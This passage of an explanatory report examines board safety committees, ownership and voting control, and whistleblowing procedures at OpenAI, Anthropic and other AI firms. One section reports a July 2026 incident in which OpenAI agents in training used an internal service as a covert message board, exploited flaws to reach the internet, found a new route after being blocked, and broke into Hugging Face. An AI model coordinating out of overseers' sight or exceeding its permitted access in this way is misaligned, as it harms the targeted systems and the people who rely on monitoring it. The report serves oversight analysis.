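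Christiano did not think AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

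The appointment makes the committee more expert and more independent. A director who has published such a high estimate of the danger would find it awkward to approve a reckless launch. But he has only one vote, and if the others outvote him, the committee's confidentiality may keep the public from finding out. His strongest protection may be his ability to resign, because people would want to know why he left.

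Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's committee also means the government loses some of his expertise. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

### Committees at Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to KSL's report on the company's October 2026 stock market filing. Neither man runs any part of Anthropic. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug companies regularly have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to put a product on the market. But neither is an AI researcher, so the committee probably depends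 on Anthropic's own scientists to explain what test results mean.

KSL's account does not describe the committee's charter or powers. The known approval rules in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, such as the vote on arguments from marginal risk, involve the whole board. The committee may prepare those votes, or it may have stronger powers of its own.

KSL also reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, will sit on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this work, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder or group. Anthropic qualifies because a trust elects most of its directors. Nominating committees often recommend who should sit on the other committees. If Anthropic's committee does this, Amodei will help choose the directors who check executives' work, including her own.

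At Google's parent, Alphabet, the Audit and Compliance Committee handled the broadest range of risks as of 2025, including data security, legal compliance and human rights. Its members are independent directors, its charter is public, and Alphabet's internal auditors give it information from outside the management chain. But Schuett noted that those auditors have often neglected AI's risks to society. The committee also has to oversee a very large company's accounts.

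Alphabet's AGI Futures Council advises the company's board and management on long-term opportunities and risks, including technical safety and security, according to Google. Its members include both directors and senior managers, like the committee OpenAI formed in May 2024 and replaced less than four months later. Including managers is sensible for long-term discussions, because they know what the company is building. It would be a poor way to decide on a launch, since some members might be the ones requesting it. Google gives that decision to DeepMind's Launch Review forum.

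As of 2024, Microsoft's board had assigned responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. This matches the company's management structure, in which Brad Smith oversees both responsible AI and public policy. The committee oversees policies and programmes and has no publicly known role in approving individual models.

Meta has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee for general risks, but its privacy committee better shows what a regulator can demand. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission on terms that required an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee chooses its members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. An outside assessor reports directly to the committee every quarter, so its members need not rely on Mark Zuckerberg's staff for information. Meta is not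 publicly known to have anything similar for the severe risks of AI models.

| Company | Body | Members | Own information and staff | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors, chaired by Zico Kolter | Observation rights at company board meetings; no publicly known staff | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | Undisclosed | Unclear |
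| Alphabet | Audit and Compliance Committee | Independent directors | Internal auditors | None publicly known |
| Alphabet | AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Managers attend as members | Advice only |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Directors | Undisclosed | None publicly known |
| Meta | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee | Independent directors | Internal auditors | None publicly known |

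### Has a committee ever stopped a release?

No board committee is publicly known to have permanently blocked a model, but OpenAI's has caused delays. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever intervened, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered six months later, under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, its requests for more data before a "final review" had ended up delaying a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

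This is decent evidence, because Kolter was in a position to know and lying under oath would have been a serious risk for him. His mention of a final review also suggests that the company waits for the committee before it launches a model, which would make the approval right real in practice. But in his testimony Kolter didn't name the models, say how long the delays were or give the committee's reasons. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept. A week to finish a test is much easier for them to accept than a refusal to release a finished product.

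The committee may also have been involved in the September 2026 decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wrote in November that the committee may oversee such decisions, but did not say who made this one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the first warning signs had appeared two months earlier. According to the company's technical report, an AI agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, in an internal service that stores software packages. Others found it and started using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the same service to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this around then.

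On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI removed the stolen access, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents found another way onto the internet the next day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

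Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee may not have known about them, may have known and left the matter to the staff, or may have privately asked for changes that did not work.

The evidence fits the first explanation best. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not realise the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, so they could hardly have explained it to the directors. The team that saw the activity in May might have warned somebody else, but OpenAI says weak escalation contributed to the incident.

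If nobody told the committee, its members did not personally decide to let the tests continue. They still bear some responsibility, because their job includes overseeing the company's safety and security processes, such as how alarms are escalated. A committee with its own staff might have asked in the spring which kinds of alarm would reach the directors, and how quickly.

Not For Private Gain goes further and rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the condition that directors consider only the mission. The break-in alone seems like weak support for that rating. The condition applies to directors, but on-call staff made the known decision to let the test run, and people can misjudge an alarm without thinking about shareholders.

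The break-in also exposed a gap in oversight organised around releases. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch review would have brought it before the committee. The committee's authority covers model development as well as deployment, which presumably includes tests, but OpenAI's 2024 promise to brief it on safety evaluations applied to major releases. Directors cannot be on call at weekends to shut down a test, but they could require someone senior to approve any restart after a model has escaped. OpenAI took two days to resume testing in July, which was long enough for such a check.

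The committee became more visible after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the committee would oversee its review of the incident and that executives were regularly briefing it on new security controls. A week later, the company said it would also take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI paused some of its training, and restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI has not said whether the committee ordered the pause or approved the restart. In its August account of the incident, the company promised clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run, but did not mention the committee.

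OpenAI then released its Astra model in early September, weeks after saying it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee presumably allowed the launch, but it has not explained why. According to the same report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its safety practices.

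Kolter's silence is weak evidence that the committee did nothing. The public knew of no interventions by the committee before he testified in May, when he described two formal requests and many smaller delays. The committee may also have acted privately in the summer of 2026. But the public cannot see any such work, so by Christiano's own standard of externally verifiable behaviour, the committee's handling of the break-in remains unproven.

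Senator Josh Hawley, who had also questioned Meta about its chatbot rules, wrote to Altman on 9 September with 16 questions and a request for records on how OpenAI handles rogue AI activity, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. California's attorney general can question OpenAI's leaders without opening an inquiry. Under the memorandum, senior company executives must be available to meet that office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not require the same of the Safety and Security Committee.

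## Who appoints the directors and who can overrule them

The OpenAI Foundation's board chooses the members of the Safety and Security Committee. The agreement with California protects the committee's power to halt a release, but a board that wanted fewer delays could still appoint directors who would seldom use it. The same problem arises one level higher, where directors who can dismiss a chief executive may hesitate to do so if somebody friendly to the chief executive can dismiss them.

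At an ordinary listed company, the shareholders choose the directors. Microsoft works this way, with one vote per share and no controlling owner. At Anthropic, an outside trust elects most of the directors and seven founders control the shareholder vote. A non-profit appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI), founders hold enough votes to choose the directors.

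### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing changed who controls the company, so descriptions from before November are partly out of date. When the offering closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. That total includes 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the offering was a record even without those shares, at $81.3 billion.

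A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong worked out who had elected each director under the old rules (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The board had seven seats. Holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock, the kind start-ups usually sell to investors, elected Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

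With one seat empty, the board had six directors and could split three against three. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had the right to elect a majority, but in early October its three directors could not have outvoted the other three on, say, a release date if Amodei opposed them.

The new rules are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October. They divide the common stock into five classes:

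- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share.
- Class N, mostly for business partners, has the same economic rights but generally no vote.
- Class T is a single share held by the trust. It generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- Class F is a single share held by the founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.
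- Class E is for employees other than the founders, and votes only on certain limited matters.

The trust therefore elects four directors, and the founders can choose the other three. Razavi's seat used to belong to the preferred investors, but the founders could now give it to someone else.

The founders' Class F share was a late addition. The first of Anthropic's seven prospectus drafts left control with the trust and did not include the share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a column by a lawyer who compared the drafts. The share was meant to help insulate the company's leaders, who had never had extra votes before, from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

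### How four founders can carry a vote

The founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share. A majority normally decides, though some decisions need more votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members therefore control the share.

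Four of the seven founders could elect a director even if the other three and every outside shareholder opposed the choice. The Class F share alone gives the four 50.1% of the vote, which is enough. Each founder's ordinary shares also carry about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the four would win by roughly 56.5% to 43.5%. Even with his sister's support, Dario Amodei would need two more founders to do this.

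Selling more stock does not weaken the founders' control, because the share gains votes as Class A shareholders do. It carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 they hold, so if new stock raised their total from 1,000 to 2,000, the share would carry about 2,008.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A shareholders' vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. The founders cannot tie if all seven vote yes or no. But if one left, the other six split evenly, and 70% of the Class A votes favored a proposal, the Class F vote would also split 70 to 30, and the public shareholders would decide the result.

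The founders' control has no fixed end date. It starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and the company takes back the share without payment after a further 450 days. Until then, the founders keep the same voting power even if their number falls, so if only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of an ordinary vote.

Founder control could help with safety, because investors who wanted a model released sooner could not replace the founders' three directors with people who would agree. But the founders include the chief executive, the president and probably the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board is supposed to oversee their decisions. The Class F share protects the founders from shareholders but adds no check on them, which leaves the trust to provide one.

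### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

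Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. One of its newer trustees is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. His experience should help the trust assess AI's effects on the economy, but it should help less with judging whether a model is hiding its abilities. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

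The rule against financial interests covers the trustees but not the directors they elect. Hastings owns 9,410 Anthropic shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. He would not personally receive the fund's gains, and $780,000 is probably a small sum for a co-founder of Netflix. Still, directors elected by the trust can have reasons to care about the share price.

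The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can only change the board. If they learned that Amodei planned to release a model within days that they considered too dangerous, they could ask the four directors they elected to stop him, and replace any who refused. If the other three directors supported the launch, all four would have to vote against it. An undecided director or an empty seat among those four would leave them without a majority.

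The trustees may not have a free choice for all four seats. Zvi describes one of those seats as "trickier" than the rest. If someone else must consent to the trust's choice for that seat, the trustees can fill only three of the seven board seats on their own, which is less than a majority.

The trustees also need to learn about the launch in time. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Responsible Scaling Policy keeps the trust informed, mainly through briefings and outside reviews added in version 3.2, and gives it a vote on arguments from marginal risk.

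These additions are useful because trustees with no staff inside the company would otherwise have little to act on. They are easier to remove than the Class T share, which is part of the company's charter, because the briefings depend on a policy the board can amend after hearing the trust's opinion. The trust's best protection is that it elects most of the directors who would vote on the amendment.

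Shareholders can also overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the charter that let them do so without the trust's consent, and inferred that the rule was in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust in the listed company if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from their Class E shares and, he adds, are almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. The employees with the most say, then, are those who plan to give their shares away. They may care less about getting rich, but a higher share price also means more money for the causes they support.

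The trust is therefore strongest when the founders or the staff are divided, and it would be weakest if the executives and employees agreed and only the trustees wanted to stop. When the founders' share eventually ends, the employees' shares end with it. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and public shareholders would elect the others.

### The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company

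The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, the commercial company, even though it owns only 26% of the equity. Microsoft and the other investors cannot outvote it on those appointments, however many shares they hold, and no group of founders has a special share.

The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the conditions they negotiated, but they don't pick the directors. The Foundation's directors therefore ordinarily have the most authority over OpenAI's directors, and all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board.

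This makes the removal power hard to use against the board as a whole. If the company's directors approved a reckless launch, the Foundation's board would have to decide that its own members had made a serious mistake as company directors, and remove them. The overlap is less of a problem when only one director has misbehaved, because the others can act against that person.

Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar of non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she considers the arrangement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mostly have made grants and had little control over the business.

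Separate boards would not remove the Foundation's financial interest. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion when it restructured, and the Foundation needs that money for its charitable work. A director with no seat on the company's board could still reason that delaying a model would leave less money for curing diseases. That motive is more respectable than personal gain, but it also favors releasing the model.

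### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no outside body like the trust or the Foundation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of Alphabet's votes as of 2025, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's. In autumn 2026, a lawsuit in Delaware challenged a change to Meta's share structure meant to preserve his control, according to Legal 500.

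SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, also has shares with ten votes each. Their holders elect most of the board, and the extra votes never expire, as Riddick, an investment director at the fund manager Aberdeen, notes in *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, describes the listing as having concentrated power in Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive.

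| Company | Who fills the board | Smallest group that can decide | Who can overrule that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | A majority of the Foundation's board | No one on appointments; two attorneys general can enforce the restructuring conditions |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors; a general shareholder vote elects three | Presumably three of five trustees for the trust's seats; four of seven founders for the others | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
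| Alphabet | Shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | No one, if the two agree |
| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg | No one |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Holders of ten-vote shares elect most directors | Elon Musk | No one |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | A broad majority of investors | No one |

A founder with most of the votes can protect a cautious policy from impatient investors, but only if the founder wants to. Page and Brin could let Google DeepMind hold back a model for a year, and other shareholders could not outvote them. At Meta, shareholders raised policy concerns at annual meetings for years, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to the Reuters report. Shareholders who wanted Meta to act earlier would have needed Zuckerberg's votes to form a majority.

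Anthropic's plan spreads this power over seven people, which is an improvement on one. If Musk makes a bad decision about a model, there may be nobody with enough votes to overrule him. At Anthropic, three founders who objected could form a majority of the seven by persuading a fourth. But the seven have worked together since leaving OpenAI and own similar numbers of shares, so they may often agree.

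### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tested its formal power in November 2023. It had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They directed the non-profit that controlled the company. The non-profit had no shareholders who could remove them, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote.

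On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave the public no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but they needed people to run the company afterwards. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, one of the directors, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had a financial reason as well as loyalty, because a planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt. Four days after the dismissal, the directors agreed to bring Altman back, and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

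In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. In it, he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had not shown Altman the memo, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussion disappear.

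Sutskever also testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Misjudging the staff was probably the board's worst mistake. The directors had prepared a case against Altman but nothing to convince the 770 people whose work gave the company its value. Sutskever said the process had been rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

In the days after the dismissal, executives warned that OpenAI might collapse without Altman. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the charter, because the non-profit owed its duty to humanity, and closing a dangerous company might serve humanity best. But it wouldn't have reassured employees who depended on their salaries, and most of the researchers could have continued the same work at Microsoft the following week.

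Sutskever's testimony is limited because he had changed sides during the crisis, was speaking two years later, and relied partly on what Murati had told him. An independent review commissioned by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. That finding fits Sutskever's memo, which was mainly about honesty, and it means the episode was not a clear case of directors trying to stop a dangerous model.

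A legal right to dismiss an executive gives a board little power if the staff will leave with that executive. No voting rule can fully fix this, because employees can always resign. A board can make resignations less likely by explaining its reasons, having a successor whom the staff respect, and acting before a share sale is under way. A safety committee that asks for a two-week delay is also much less likely to prompt resignations than a board that dismisses a popular chief executive.

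Anthropic's rules make the staff's influence more formal. Its employees could join the founders in a vote against the trust and keep their jobs, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to overturn their board's decision. A vote would be less chaotic and might spare the company a collapse, but it would also make it easier for insiders to overrule the people meant to restrain them.

### Guardians who do too much

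Legal scholars have mostly worried that bodies like the trust will be too weak. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that such bodies can also be too strong. They study companies that take money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed people, whom they call "mission guardians", decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They know of only three companies where the guardians' mission was sharply at odds with the investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

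Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward managers for raising profits but cannot pay guardians for doing their job well, because it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity. They say this lack of incentives and supervision may let guardians go too far, whereas the usual conclusion is that guardians will give in to investors, business partners, founders and employees with shares. In the worst case, guardians who go too far harm investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

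Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they considered the licensee's sales inconsistent with the mission.

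The announcement led to boycotts, lawsuits and several US states selling their Unilever securities. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and its chief executive resigned during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, so the directors who had tried to end those sales under one contract lost all control over them.

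Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors put the whole company at risk by dismissing Altman. He came back, and most of them left. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later quit and started ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

Anthropic's guardians have avoided a crisis of this kind. Fried and Reiter suggest this may be because a supermajority of stockholders could fire them, which they call a "kill switch". They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that one or two companies with guardians would do society much good, because competitors would take up profitable projects the guardians turned down.

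Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Readers should know this, particularly since so much depends on the paper's interpretation of two events, but it is no reason to dismiss the paper.

### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that their sample is tiny. Both of the companies with guardians whom investors could not remove had a public crisis. Ben & Jerry's ran for 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI's came about four years after it first took investors' money. The failure rate is therefore 100% if counted by company, but about 8% a year if counted over the combined 25 years of operation. A new company can't learn much about its own chances from either figure.

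The definition of a guardian also affects the result. The Hershey Trust controls a chocolate company and the Novo Nordisk Foundation a drug company, both with outside investors. Fried and Reiter exclude them because the controlling bodies' missions fit well with making money. The distinction is fair, but it leaves only companies where a serious fight was likely from the start. The cases can show that such fights are damaging, but not that independent control usually leads to one.

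OpenAI fits the theory less well than Ben & Jerry's does. Altman's dismissal frightened investors for a weekend, but by October 2024 new investors valued the company at $157 billion, well above the $86 billion valuation in the planned share sale. And if the directors acted mainly because they thought Altman was dishonest, they did what an ordinary board might have done for its shareholders. Fried and Reiter attribute the dismissal only partly to the safety mission.

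Both cases can also be read as showing that the guardians had enough power to start a fight but too little to win it. Unilever controlled the operations and finances of Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft. On this reading, the mission suffered because the guardians lost, which is close to what the usual critics of weak guardians would predict. A company could then reduce the danger by giving guardians less power, as Fried and Reiter suggest, or by giving them more control over what their opponents used against them.

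Anthropic's record is also hard to interpret. The trustees may have behaved sensibly because others could remove them. They may also have had no serious disagreement with the founders, or had one and quietly given way. Outsiders could not tell which happened, because the trust would appear to work in each case.

### A guardian whom others can remove

If investors can fire the guardians, the guardians may avoid any decision that would make investors want to fire them. Fried and Reiter accept this drawback, writing that the kill switch reduces the guardians' power to achieve their mission and makes them more likely to do too little.

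If removing the trustees takes a supermajority, they can annoy many shareholders and still keep their posts. They could probably support a delay of a few weeks, which most investors would reluctantly accept. They would be at greater risk of removal if they tried to block the company's most profitable product for a year, although this is the sort of decision that might justify having a trust.

The listing has changed who could remove the trust's protection. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, the full details were not public and the founders had no special share. Their special share, Class F, now has 50.1% of a general vote, and the founders' own shares add about 11%, leaving outside investors with at most 39%. Unless the override uses a separate count that excludes the Class F share, investors cannot remove the protection by themselves, but on Zvi's reading the founders and the staff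 can.

That weakens the paper's reassurance to investors, who would need the founders to agree that the trustees had gone too far. It also changes the objection, because the trustees have less reason to fear impatient shareholders. This should make it easier for them to support an expensive safety measure that the founders also want. But the executives who make the release decisions could help overrule the trustees, so the trustees are least secure when they disagree with Amodei and his colleagues about whether a model is safe.

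The trustees would have some leverage in that dispute. The founders would need the employees' votes, and many Anthropic employees joined because they worry about AI. If the trustees published a clear warning about a model, some of those employees might refuse to help overrule them. OpenAI's directors did not give their staff that choice in 2023, because they did not explain what Altman had done.

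## How concerns reach executives, directors and outsiders

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 got much of their evidence from two of his executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. Boards without their own staff usually depend on someone inside the company to tell them about problems.

Most concerns start below the executive level. A tester who thinks a report exaggerates how well a safeguard works would normally tell her line manager, and most disagreements should end there, because the manager can quickly check the same data. If the manager wrote the report or dismisses her concern, she might go to the safety officer, a compliance team, an anonymous line, a director or, if all of those fail, a regulator. A concern can stop with any of these people if they decide it isn't worth passing on.

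### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The two companies had a joint safety board to review models before release, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam's summary of an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The investigation, published in The New Yorker in April 2026, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

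OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them, Tasha McCauley, after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but did not mention the test, according to Windows Central, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report.

Altman may not have known about the test. Madhyamam also reports that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time, which would make this mainly a failure between two companies. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, instead lists the test among the things he failed to tell the board. Whoever at OpenAI advised against the plan must have known about it, but that person may not have been Altman.

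According to the same summary, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Toner has said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", according to Silicon UK.

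Senior executives could have the same difficulty. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This episode was separate from the test in India. Toner and Murati had both come into conflict with Altman, and Murati now runs another AI company, but she was testifying under oath.

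The India test was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The test was limited, but it showed them that a partner could ignore the joint safety board and they might never hear about it. It would have helped to require the joint board's chair to write to the directors of both companies within a day whenever anyone deployed a model without the board's approval.

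### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI opened its current anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. When insiders publicly called for better whistleblower protections that June, OpenAI cited the line in its reply, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, after criticism of agreements that discouraged former staff from speaking badly of the company.

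The latest version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law or company policy. Employees can report it to a manager, the Compliance team, human resources, the legal department or security investigators, or use the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to a team and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. It may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations.

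OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings, because judging those concerns takes a lot of context. If that does not work, employees can go to Compliance, openly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance asks subject experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can close the matter on that basis, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

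OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and it gives no deadline for completing a review. It promises to tell people who report anonymously when the review is over, but it does not promise to give them the reasons for the outcome.

The separate procedure is justified because two researchers can honestly disagree about a test, and it would be unfair to investigate one of them for it. The procedure could also help the tester with the exaggerated report, because an executive who saw only that report did not have enough information. It would do little about an executive who saw all the evidence and still made a reckless choice.

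It can be hard to know which procedure applies. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. A tester who sees that a report leaves out failed tests probably doesn't know whether somebody left them out on purpose. Her complaint may get an investigator and a 30-day deadline only if Compliance suspects the omission was intentional.

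The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, had sent OpenAI criticisms of its earlier policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive policy published by a frontier developer. But it found no way to appeal, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. The conflict check should keep an accused executive from handling the case, but OpenAI does not specify who would take over if, for example, the chief executive were accused.

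Today, an employee could report something like the India test, since the policy covers OpenAI's partners as well as its staff. But whether the directors heard about it could still depend on Compliance.

### Anthropic's reports to the board

Anthropic published its policy on reporting and retaliation in December 2025. The policy covered suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published at the time, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom AIWI identified as Jared Kaplan. Reports about him went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Employees could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service.

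Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the update on 24 March. According to Anthropic, the update added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help employees who are unsure, because they can ask without accusing a colleague.

Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can choose who receives their report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Complaints about the officer go to at least one director, which is better than sending them only to the president but does not guarantee that an outsider sees them, because Daniela and Dario Amodei are both directors. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic could fix both problems by sending complaints about either person to the two outside directors on its safety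 and risk committee.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and document its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate, and promptly tells directors about any substantiated report involving a material safety risk. Including unsubstantiated reports makes it harder for executives to hide a complaint from the board by dismissing it. But a quarterly update could be a single line in a table, and directors would have to ask for the file to learn more.

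The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't set a specific deadline for any of this or specify what the company will tell the person who reported the breach. It bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

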